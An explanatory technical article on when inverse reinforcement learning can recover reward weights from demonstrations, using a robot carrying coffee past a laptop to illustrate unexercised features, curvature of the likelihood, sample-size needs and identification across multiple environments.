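# Identifiability of reward weights when demonstrations say nothing about some features

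## What does it mean to recover reward weights from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from observed behaviour. One common use is teaching by example. To teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop, a person guides the arm through the task a few times. An IRL program then searches for a reward function that explains those movements, and the robot plans its own movements to score well on it.

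Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe how this can go wrong. The person keeps the cup upright on every run, but its distance from the laptop varies. This could mean that the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or that they mind a good deal but had no attention left for the laptop while holding the cup level and avoiding collisions. The program still has to assign a weight to distance from the laptop, and in the example the robot ends up carrying the cup level but uncomfortably close to the laptop.

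Copying the movements directly would avoid the question, but Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a slight change in the surroundings can make a copied rule of behaviour useless, while a reward function usually carries over. They describe a helicopter project in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. But mistakes in the reward carry over too. A zero weight on laptop distance, harmless during the demonstrations, does damage when somebody later leaves the laptop in the cup's way.

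### Trajectories, features and weights

The *environment* is everything about the task except what the person wants: the table, the objects on it, the movements the arm can make and the result of each movement. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word to mean a Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step decisions) without its reward function. A *trajectory*, written τ, is one complete run through the environment as a sequence of states. In Merker and colleagues' simulation, it consists of 21 snapshots of the arm and the objects. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the person produced.

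A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour. The simulated cup task has four: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to a human nearby, height above the table, and how upright the cup stands. Feature number i has the symbol φ_i, and φ_i(τ) is its sum over all the states of a trajectory. The *reward weight* θ_i expresses how much the person values that feature. The reward of a whole trajectory is the weighted sum

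R(τ) = θ_1 φ_1(τ) + θ_2 φ_2(τ) + … + θ_k φ_k(τ).

A positive weight on laptop distance means that the person prefers the cup to stay away from the laptop. The ratio of two weights determines how the person trades one feature against the other. For example, θ_laptop divided by θ_upright determines how much tilt the person would accept for a given gain in distance. Recovering the reward weights means inferring the θ_i from demonstrations, given a known list of features.

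### The Boltzmann model and maximum-entropy IRL

Nobody moves a cup along exactly the same line twice, so IRL needs a rule that links reward to behaviour and leaves room for variation. A standard choice is the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that a person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ | θ) = exp(Σ_i θ_i φ_i(τ)) / Z(θ).

Here Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every trajectory open to the person, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the probability of one trajectory by that of another cancels Z and leaves

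log [P(τ) / P(τ′)] = Σ_i θ_i (φ_i(τ) − φ_i(τ′)).

Suppose two paths are alike except that one scores one unit higher on laptop distance. If θ_laptop is 0, the person chooses them equally often. If it is 1, the person chooses the path farther from the laptop about 2.7 times as often as the other, and if it is 2, about 7.4 times as often. We can therefore calculate the weight from how often the person chooses each path. But θ_i affects these choices only through its product with the difference in φ_i, so choices between paths with the same φ_i give no information about θ_i.

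Economists call the same formula the logit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields arrived at it separately and explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, the person always takes the option they value most, and their choices look random only because an observer cannot see some of their reasons. In the IRL version, the randomness comes from the objective itself, which includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Both versions give the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from the formula whether a close pass by the laptop was a slip or had a reason that no feature records.

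Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the formula differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from the average value of each feature in the demonstrations and look for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same averages. Many distributions have these averages, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no trajectory more than the averages require. In a deterministic environment, this distribution has exactly the Boltzmann form.

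Fitting the weights then goes in steps. The program starts from some guess at θ and computes the average of each feature that the model predicts under that guess. It compares this with the demonstrated average. The difference,

(average φ_i in the demonstrations) − (average φ_i under the model),

is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ_i. If the demonstrations stay further from the laptop than the model predicts, the program raises θ_laptop; if they come closer, it lowers it. It stops when all the averages match.

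Suppose now that the person's runs keep the cup 30 centimetres from the laptop on average, and that a model with θ_laptop = 0 also predicts 30 centimetres. The slope is then zero, so the weight stays at zero. This match can come from a person who does not care about the laptop or from one who cares but was not looking.

If the reward is linear in the features, a model that matches the demonstrator's feature averages earns as much reward on average as the demonstrator did, whatever the true weights are. That makes the method good for imitation, and it explains how a program can predict behaviour well without anyone knowing whether its weights are right. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns. Its most likely routes overlapped with 78.8% of the distance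 on routes held back for testing, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. These scores measure prediction, and there was no list of the drivers' true weights to check the learned ones against. If a teacher is distracted, a robot that matches the demonstrations will also reproduce the resulting mistakes.

### Identification and estimation

Demonstrations can fail to reveal the right weights for two reasons. The first is *estimation* error, which comes from having a finite sample and shrinks with more data. After ten runs with the cup, the average distance to the laptop is still rough, and one odd run can shift it. The second is a lack of *identification*, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the weights. A weight is *identifiable* if the distribution of behaviour determines it. If it does not, we are left with an *identified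 set* of all the weight vectors that fit the observed behaviour equally well.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explicitly separate estimating the demonstrator's policy from inferring the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can estimate it by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and under mild conditions these estimates converge to the true probabilities as observations accumulate. The inverse problem is to find which rewards could have produced the policy, assuming the policy is known perfectly. Cao and colleagues prove that more than one reward always fits if the reward can be any function of state and action and the environment stays fixed.

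For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. However, their measure scales an error in the weights by how much the fit curves in that direction, so an error of any size in a flat direction counts as zero.

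### Ambiguities that all IRL shares

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the modern form of the problem and characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, for reasons that have nothing to do with laptops in particular:

- If the program assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour at all, since every action is then as good as every other.
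- Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best trajectory where it was. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.
- A constant bonus in every state, whatever the person does, adds the same amount to all trajectories of equal length and changes no choice between them.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on later rewards, and the best policy stays the same.

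One example of shaping without discounting is to reward the arm for every centimetre the cup moves towards the goal and penalise it equally for every centimetre the cup moves away. Over a whole run, these rewards and penalties add up to the distance from start to goal, whatever route the cup takes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping always preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

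The Boltzmann model removes some of this ambiguity. If the weights were all zero, the person would pick among paths at random, and a cup that stays level on every run rules that out. The scale of the weights also matters once the program fixes how noisy the person is, because larger weights then mean more consistent choices. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Boltzmann behaviour in one environment leaves shaping undetermined even in the limit of infinite data, along with certain rearrangements of reward among the chance outcomes of an action. A short, fixed list of features reduces the ambiguity further, since a constant or a shaping term can be added only if some combination of the features reproduces it.

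Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the application. Amin and Singh similarly treat scale and added constants as questions of how to write a reward down, and reserve the term "experimental unidentifiability" for rewards that agree on the behaviour seen so far but are not merely rescaled copies of each other.

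Demonstrations that contain no information about one feature create another problem of this more serious kind. They may leave θ_laptop undetermined even after we fix the scale, rule out the zero reward and disallow shaping. Suppose weights of 0 and 5 fit the demonstrations equally well because the laptop was never in the way. Once the laptop is on the straight line to the goal, a robot with a weight of 0 carries the coffee directly over the keyboard, while a robot with a weight of 5 goes around it.

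### Four things that can lie behind a missing signal

The laptop feature is *unexercised* if its value hardly differs among the trajectories available to the demonstrator. For example, if the laptop is at the far edge of the table, every path the arm can follow may pass it at about the same distance. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edges of the workspace as a typical cause. The feature may still be unexercised even if the distance varies across demonstrations. If the cup's start and goal change between runs, its distance from the laptop changes too, but the person may have had no real choice of distance within any single run.

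An *unattended* feature could have taken a different value and may matter to the person, but it did not guide their behaviour. For example, the teacher would hate to see coffee on the laptop but was watching the rim of the cup. The robotics papers represent this with an *attention coefficient* β_i, which multiplies θ_i in the Boltzmann formula and is near 0 for an unattended feature. A large weight without attention therefore predicts the same behaviour as a weight of zero.

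A person still attends to a *low-priority* feature. They value distance from the laptop, so θ_laptop is small but not zero, and they give up that distance when it conflicts with something else. The person tends to move the cup wide of the laptop on an open table, but moves it close when the wide path would force an awkward tilt.

*Indifference* means that the feature's true weight is zero. For example, the laptop is broken and about to be recycled, so the person would not steer round it even with attention to spare.

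What the robot should do next depends on the case. If the teacher is indifferent to the laptop, the robot can take the shortest path. If avoiding the laptop is a low priority, the teacher wants the robot to keep clear of it when doing so barely affects what they care about more. A teacher who wasn't paying attention may want the robot to stay well away from the laptop every time, even though the demonstrations suggest otherwise. If the demonstrations never exercised the feature, the teacher could want any of these.

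Published work often makes fewer distinctions. Merker and colleagues distinguish inattention to a feature from a feature that the person "deliberately deprioritized", and represent the latter with a weight near zero, which groups low priority with indifference. Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), sorts features into those that the teaching covered well, those that are irrelevant to the task, and *underspecified* ones, which matter to the task but whose weights the demonstrations leave undetermined. It treats an apple lying on the table as irrelevant. That classification comes from a language model, which estimates from a description of the task how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and not from how the person moved the cup.

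## Why can more demonstrations fail to determine a weight?

The clearest case is an unexercised feature, such as distance to a laptop at the far edge of the table. If the total distance is the same for every path the arm can follow, say 12 units, the factor exp(12 θ_laptop) appears in the Boltzmann formula's exponential for each path and in every term of Z(θ). It therefore cancels, and each path's probability is the same whether θ_laptop is 0, 5 or −40. Demonstrations can't favour one value over another, whether we have ten or a thousand. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this as a fact about the model that holds whatever method we use to fit it.

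In less clear-cut cases, the person may have only a little room to move the cup away from the laptop, or may have to move it closer to somebody's elbow to do so. We can analyze all these cases together using the curvature of the log-likelihood.

### Curvature and covariance

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. Averaged over demonstrations, it is

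ℓ(θ) = Σ_i θ_i φ̄_i − log Z(θ),

where φ̄_i is the demonstrated average of feature i. Fitting the model means finding the top of this function. If the function falls away steeply on both sides of the top, the demonstrations hold the weight in place. If it stays level, they don't. The second derivatives measure this, and the matrix that contains them is the *Hessian*.

The first part of ℓ is linear in the weights, so it has no curvature, and everything depends on log Z. Its first derivative with respect to θ_i is the model's own average of feature i:

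E_θ[φ_i] = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) φ_i(τ).

To differentiate again, we need to know how the probabilities change as θ_j rises. Paths with more than the average amount of feature j gain probability and paths with less lose it, at the rate P(τ | θ)(φ_j(τ) − E_θ[φ_j]). Substituting this gives

∂² log Z / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) φ_i(τ) (φ_j(τ) − E_θ[φ_j]) = Cov_θ(φ_i, φ_j).

The Hessian of the log-likelihood is therefore minus the covariance matrix of the trajectory features under the model. If we change several weights at once, in proportions v_1, …, v_k, the curvature in that direction is

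−Var_θ(Σ_i v_i φ_i(τ)).

If a combination of features has no variance, the log-likelihood has no curvature in the corresponding direction. Its slope there is also zero, because a combination that never varies must have the same average in the demonstrations and the model. The log-likelihood is therefore constant along that direction, however far the weights move.

*Exponential families* (Dudley, 2013) proves this for the wider class of distributions that includes the Boltzmann model. Dudley proves the converse by taking logarithms. If θ and θ′ give the same distribution, then Σ_i (θ_i − θ′_i) φ_i(τ) is the same for every trajectory. So two weight vectors are indistinguishable only if their difference gives a weighted sum of features that the person could not vary.

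The Hessian depends on the weights and the trajectories available to the person, not on the demonstrations. Collecting n demonstrations multiplies the curvature of the total log-likelihood by n, so if the curvature along a weight is zero for one demonstration, it stays zero for any number of them.

The program also computes the covariance only over trajectories available in the same scene. If the layout changes between runs, each layout has its own Z, and the program computes a covariance for each layout and adds them up. Differences in laptop distance between layouts, which the person did not choose, add nothing to the sum.

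### Which differences in the weights are invisible

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general version of the result that allows continuous movements and chance events. Two weight vectors θ and θ′ give the same distribution of trajectories exactly when θ − θ′ lies in the *kernel* of the Hessian, the set of directions v in which the curvature is zero. The kernel is the same for every θ because the Boltzmann model gives every available trajectory some probability, so a combination of features that is constant under one set of weights is constant under all of them.

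This lets us check for problems in advance. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program can compute the determined directions once, before any demonstrations, by setting all the weights to zero and simulating a demonstrator who acts at random. For the cup task, we would simulate an arm moving at random and find which combinations of features its actions can change.

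Variation in a feature does not help determine its weight if the variation comes only from chance. Suppose a joint in the arm sometimes slips and swings the cup towards or away from the laptop, and the person can do nothing about it. Laptop distance then varies a good deal, even within one layout. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the covariance of the trajectory features into a part due to the person's actions and a part due to chance, including the chance that sets the starting position. Only the part due to actions enters the Hessian. If slips cause all the variation in laptop distance, θ_laptop is as undetermined as it was with the laptop at the far edge of the table.

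In that situation a fitting program may push the weight to the limit the programmer set, which is worse than returning an arbitrary number. Errors in the recordings make the demonstrated and predicted averages of laptop distance differ slightly by chance, and no change in θ_laptop can close the gap. The program therefore keeps moving the weight in the same direction until it reaches the limit. More demonstrations shrink the gap but don't remove it. Villin and colleagues prevent this drift by projecting the undetermined directions out of the problem before fitting.

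Without slips, θ_laptop stays at its starting value, or goes to zero if the program penalises large weights. If a Bayesian program's prior treats θ_laptop as independent of the other weights, its posterior for θ_laptop is the same as its prior.

### What the 1/n rate covers

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate applies to the quantity

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ),

where θ̂ is the estimate and H is the Hessian with its sign reversed, so that more curvature means a larger number. If the environment is deterministic and the person really follows the Boltzmann model, this quantity averages about k/n for large n, where k is the number of weights. In a direction with curvature λ, an ordinary squared error e² counts as λe². Each direction's share of the total is about 1/n, so e² is about 1/(λn). Halving the curvature doubles the number of demonstrations we need for the same accuracy.

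A better estimator would not help much, because the same paper gives a matching lower bound for deterministic environments. For any estimator, there are true weights for which the error is at least a fixed multiple of k/n with probability at least one half. This holds even if we already know that the true weights lie in a small neighbourhood.

In a kernel direction λ is zero, so errors there do not count. The main theorem excludes such directions by assuming that the curvature exceeds some positive number in every direction. The smaller that number, the more demonstrations are needed before the guarantee applies. For cases where the assumption fails, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a version of the proof that treats weight vectors as equivalent if they differ only by a kernel direction. That version bounds the error in θ only outside the kernel.

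Estimated weights can fit the demonstrations well even when the demonstrations don't determine all of them. For estimates near the best-fitting weights, the paper shows that the error in the Hessian measure is proportional, up to constants, to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. An error in the weights therefore adds to the Hessian measure only to the extent that it changes behaviour in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations.

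An error in a kernel direction starts to matter when the environment changes. Villin and colleagues bound the reward a robot loses in a new environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second depends on how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to the undetermined directions, and further demonstrations in the old environments cannot reduce it. This fits their simulations on small, randomly generated decision problems, where methods that learned from one environment increasingly stalled as the ten environments they had to work in became less alike.

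### How many choices a weight needs

The simplest version of the cup task is a choice between two routes that are alike except that one passes closer to the laptop. It is convenient here to measure proximity to the laptop instead of distance from it, so that somebody who wants the cup kept away has a negative weight. Let the close route score one unit more on proximity than the far one, and let θ = −2. The person then takes the close route with probability

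e^−2 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.119

and the far route with probability 0.881. The proximity score is therefore 1 with probability 0.119 and 0 otherwise, and its variance is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. By the result above, this is also the curvature that each choice adds, or the *information* per choice.

After n such choices, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(0.105 n), which falls to 0.5 at n ≈ 38. The estimate is still rough even with 38 choices. With a true weight of −2, it would fall outside the range −2.5 to −1.5 about a third of the time.

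Suppose the laptop is within reach in only one scene in 100. The usual formula for the information in such two-way choices sums p(1 − p)x² over the choices, where x is the difference between the options. *Prediction model for rare events in longitudinal follow-up and resampling methods* (2023) gives this formula for logistic regression. Because x is 0 in the other 99 scenes, the average information per demonstration falls to 0.00105, and the number of demonstrations needed rises to about 3,800. A researcher who stops at 38 has a 68% chance of recording no relevant scene at all. If the laptop is never within reach, the sum stays at zero and no number of demonstrations can determine the weight.

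| Situation | θ | Chance of taking the close route | Information per demonstration | Demonstrations for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes equally close to the laptop | any | 50% | 0 | no number suffices |
| Laptop within reach in 1 scene in 100 | −2 | 11.9% when within reach | 0.00105 | about 3,800 |
| Routes differ by 0.1 units | −2 | 45% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |
| Routes differ by 1 unit | −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | about 38 |
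| Routes differ by 1 unit | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| Routes differ by 1 unit | −6 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

The number of demonstrations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the routes, so it takes many to learn the weight on a laptop that the person can avoid only slightly. This is in principle a problem of estimation, since enough data would solve it. But a person who teaches a robot gives perhaps ten demonstrations, so a weight that needs 1,600 stays undetermined in practice.

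The row with θ = 0 shows a well-determined zero. If the person could take either route and took each about half the time, 16 choices put the weight within about 0.5 of zero, although inattention could produce the same even split. The program also reports an estimate of zero when the laptop was never within reach. We can tell these two zeros apart by checking the curvature as well as the estimate.

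For longer tasks, in which the demonstrator passes through many states, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a related bound. The chance that N demonstrations miss at least one of the states the expert sometimes visits is at most the number of such states times (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single demonstration visits the rarest of them. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends mainly on how rare that state is, and collecting more demonstrations of common states is a slow way to observe it.

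### What the person could have done and what they did

If the cup passes the laptop at exactly 40 centimetres in all ten recordings, the arm may be on a rail that fixes its path, or the table may be open and the person could have taken the cup over the keyboard but never did. Laptop distance has no variance in either case, so a program that used only the recordings would treat the two cases alike.

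The covariance in the Hessian is different because it is taken over the trajectories that are possible under the model. It is zero on the rail but positive on the open table for every finite weight, so the ten recordings are informative there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about travellers, whose choices reveal what they value only relative to the options they had.

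With two routes that differ by one unit, the probability that somebody takes the far route ten times out of ten is

- 1 in 1,024 if θ = 0,
- about 28% if θ = −2,
- about 98% if θ = −6,
- less than one in a billion if θ = 2.

Ten consistent choices multiply the odds of a weight of −2 over indifference by nearly 290. They practically rule out that the person likes having coffee near the laptop. So when a person could approach something but consistently avoids it, that is strong evidence about the sign of the weight.

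The ten choices are much weaker evidence about the size of the weight. They favour −6 over −2 by a factor of only 3.5, and they barely favour −20 over −6. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight becomes more negative, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity. The data bound the weight only from above, since weights above about −1.05 would give ten far routes less than a 5% chance.

If the true weight is −6, this situation lasts a long time because the person takes the close route only about once in 400 choices. Each choice carries information of about 0.0025. After 38 choices, enough to estimate a weight of −2 with a standard error of 0.5, there is a 91% chance that the person has never taken the close route. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that when one outcome is rare, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of rare outcomes, not the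 sample size. In the cup example, a standard error of 0.5 corresponds to four or five close passes on average, which requires 38 choices at θ = −2 and 1,600 at θ = −6.

The required number of choices grows roughly in proportion to e^|θ|, so each extra unit of weight multiplies it by 2.7. Researchers who train language models on human comparisons face the same problem. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) observes that one answer often beats another almost every time, which implies a very large reward difference. In earlier guarantees, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the scale of the reward, and the paper gives an algorithm that avoids this growth by choosing what to compare. With the cup, the equivalent would be a scene where the close route has a compensating advantage, such as a much steadier grip. A person's choice gives the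 most information when they are torn between the two options, up to 0.25 per choice for a difference of one unit.

Whether the size of the weight matters depends on what the robot will do. If it can always go round the laptop without making anything else worse, knowing the sign is enough. If going round means tilting the cup or passing close to somebody's face, weights of −2 and −6 can lead to different routes.

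All this depends on the program having the right list of alternatives. If the programmer assumes the arm could move freely over the table, but a short power cable kept it away from the laptop, the program will attribute the cable's effect to a strong dislike of laptops. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can reflect a constraint as if it were a preference. Conversely, if the program leaves out paths close to the laptop that the person could have taken, it discards good evidence of avoidance.

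### Features that move together

A feature can vary freely and still have an undetermined weight. Suppose the owner of the laptop sits directly behind it, so that whenever the cup comes closer to the laptop it comes closer to the owner by the same amount. For every available path,

φ_owner(τ) = φ_laptop(τ) + c,

with both features measured as proximity. The two terms in the reward then add up to (θ_laptop + θ_owner) φ_laptop(τ), plus a constant that cancels. The demonstrations determine the sum of the weights and nothing else about them. If the sum is −2, the pairs (−2, 0), (0, −2), (−1, −1) and (3, −5) all fit equally well, including the last, on which the robot would seek out the laptop.

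Each feature has plenty of variance on its own, but their difference has none, so the direction (1, −1) lies in the kernel of the Hessian. Checking the features one at a time would miss this. Dudley shows how to remove such a dependence in general, by writing the redundant feature as a combination of the others plus a constant, deleting it, and adding its weight to theirs in the right proportions. The resulting model predicts the same behaviour with one fewer weight. But if we delete the owner feature, we can't read the remaining weight as the value of protecting the laptop, because it now includes the owner's weight too.

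A program that keeps both features will usually split the weight between them. If it starts from (0, 0), both weights receive the same correction at every step and end at (−1, −1). The equal split comes entirely from the starting point, so it is not evidence that the teacher cares equally about the laptop and its owner. If the owner later moves to another chair, the robot will give the laptop and its owner equal room, although the teacher may have cared about only one of them.

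Strongly correlated features cause a milder version of the problem. If two features have correlation ρ under the model, separating their weights to a given accuracy takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many demonstrations as it would if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99.

*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, in the documentation for the EconIRL software package, gives a version of the test that needs no probabilities. It uses a matrix X whose rows are the feature differences between the available actions. If some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, then θ and θ + v imply the same differences in reward everywhere, and no method that uses only those differences can distinguish them. Otherwise, the reward differences determine θ.

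When applied to single steps, however, this test can wrongly suggest that a weight can't be identified. The distance from the cup to the laptop depends on where the cup is now, so it is the same whether the person is about to push left or right, and its column in X is all zeros. EconIRL notes that such a feature can still affect choices, because left and right lead to different positions later. Independent columns are therefore sufficient but not necessary for identification in that setting. The covariance takes the later positions into account because it compares totals over whole trajectories.

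### A demonstrator who never errs

As the weights grow, the person's choices become more consistent and the exceptions that reveal the size of a weight disappear. In the limit, the person always takes the best path. Many IRL methods assume exactly this, and the mathematics then changes from frequencies to inequalities. If the person takes τ when τ′ was available, all we learn is that

Σ_i θ_i (φ_i(τ) − φ_i(τ′)) ≥ 0.

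If a person accepts one unit of tilt to avoid one unit of laptop proximity, then θ_tilt ≥ θ_laptop. Setting θ_tilt = −1 fixes the scale, so θ_laptop is at most −1. If on another occasion the same person lets the cup pass one unit closer to the laptop rather than accept three units of tilt, then θ_laptop ≥ −3. Together the two choices place θ_laptop between −3 and −1.

If the person chooses optimally, watching them repeat these two choices a hundred times would not narrow the range, because the same choice always gives the same inequality. Only a new trade-off, such as an offer of two units of tilt, can narrow it. Under the Boltzmann model, repetition helps because how often the person makes each choice depends on the size of the weight.

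Each inequality cuts the space of weight vectors in half along a plane through the origin. The identified set is what remains after all the cuts. It is a cone, since multiplying a weight vector by a positive number doesn't change which inequalities it satisfies. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the construction for tasks with many steps, building on Ng and Russell. Each state gives one inequality for every alternative to the action the person takes. The inequality compares the expected feature totals that follow from the two actions if the person acts optimally afterwards. Demonstrations supply the inequalities only for the states and actions they contain.

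If a laptop is never within reach, its feature difference is zero in every inequality. The cone is then unbounded in both directions along θ_laptop, just as the log-likelihood was flat along θ_laptop in the Boltzmann case.

The two models lead to different conclusions when a person steadily avoids the laptop on an open table. If the far route is otherwise as good as the near one, an optimal demonstrator's choice of it shows only that θ_laptop ≤ 0. The weight could still be zero, because an indifferent person who never errs may take the far route every time, perhaps out of habit. In the Boltzmann model, an indifferent person takes each route half the time, which is why ten far routes in a row were such strong evidence against indifference. The strong evidence about the weight's sign therefore comes partly from the behaviour and partly from an assumption about how people act when they don't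 care. Amin and Singh accept the corresponding ambiguity for the reward as a whole and require an algorithm to identify only rewards that are not constant.

Some points in the cone are better guesses than others. In the tilt example, θ_laptop = −1 is on the edge of the range. At that weight, the path the person took ties with one they rejected, so a robot might take either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that a reward from the interior of the set produces only the ties that every fitting reward produces. This is a reason to give the robot −2 instead of −1 or −3, although −1.1 fits the person's choices just as well.

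Real demonstrators make mistakes, and one careless choice can produce a strict inequality that excludes the true weights. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) therefore assumes only that the expert comes within ε of the best achievable reward, which loosens each inequality by ε. The identified set remains convex but is no longer a cone, because a small weight vector may satisfy the loosened inequalities while a larger multiple of it does not. On the open table, the condition θ_laptop ≤ 0 becomes θ_laptop ≤ ε, so even a person who steers wide of the laptop every time might slightly prefer to have the cup near it.

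## Which tasks and environments make the weights recoverable?

If more demonstrations in the same scene cannot determine a weight, changing the scene may help, depending on the kind of ambiguity that remains. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, possibly with a constant added. They call this ambiguity *representational*, and no experiment can remove it. All other ambiguity is *experimental*, meaning that the rival rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment.

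Their example is a walled grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x. This could mean that only x carries a reward, or that another cell, y, carries a smaller one, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. When the walls are moved, the agent's behaviour in one new layout shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which limits how much smaller y's reward can be.

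An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to recover the rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. The next experiment pairs up the chosen states, and this repeats until only the best state remains. The worst state is found in a similar way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Since each experiment can test all the states at once, 100 states take about 21 experiments for an accuracy of one per cent: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to narrow down the odds by repeated halving.

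An experimenter can't rebuild a real environment, such as a kitchen table, this freely, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. For an experimenter with a fixed list of environments, they propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does in it. This needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also measured the error from using a single environment. In a 10-by-10 maze, one cell had a reward of 10 and five cells had a reward of 1. They tried more than a thousand combinations of one maze and one fitting setting, and even the best combination got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5.

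### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh assume a demonstrator who never errs. Cao and colleagues study the Boltzmann case, in which the probability of an action satisfies

log π(a | s) = f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and v is the value function, the total reward the person can expect from a state onwards. We observe the left-hand side, but we can choose any v and solve for a reward f that fits. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 numbers. The behaviour gives 4 independent probabilities per state, or 40 in all, so 10 numbers remain free, one for each state.

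Rewards can be hard to recover because an action can be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. Suppose pushing the cup left gives an immediate reward a, because the movement is comfortable, and a reward b one step later, because of where the cup then stands. If the alternative is worth nothing, the log-odds of pushing left are a + γb. With γ = 0.95 and observed log-odds of 1.95, the rewards could be a = 1 and b = 1, or a = 1.95 and b = 0. If we also observe the person with γ = 0.25 and find log-odds of 1.25, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.7b = 0.7, so both rewards must be 1.

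Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in two environments with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant, if any other change to the reward would alter behaviour in at least one of them. The environments may differ in their discount or in where actions lead. In a simulation with 10 states, the researchers fitted a reward to the exact behaviour under a discount of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When the researchers added the behaviour under a discount of 0.25, all six fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. We can't directly set how much a person discounts later steps, but we can change how likely a run is to stop early, which gives the person a similar reason to discount them.

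The theorem requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If the reward could also depend on the next state, demonstrations from environments with the same discount could not reveal the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell.

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check as stated, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They build a matrix from the two discounts and the two sets of transition probabilities, with two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix is one less than its number of columns. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments passed this test, as did a pair of 100-cell grids that differed only in how often a move went astray (40% of the time in one and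 20% in the other). The test extends to any number of demonstrators with the same reward.

Recovery can also fail no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes something that changes on its own and that the person can't influence, such as the wind. A bonus for a north wind alters no choice in any environment, so no set of experts can reveal it. Restricting the reward to a few features can remove this problem. Rolland and colleagues simulate a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts at random. With 400 states and an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552, short of the required 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the enlarged matrix reached its full rank of 803, and they recovered the three weights exactly. No combination of these features depends on productivity alone, so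 the restriction excludes rewards like the wind bonus.

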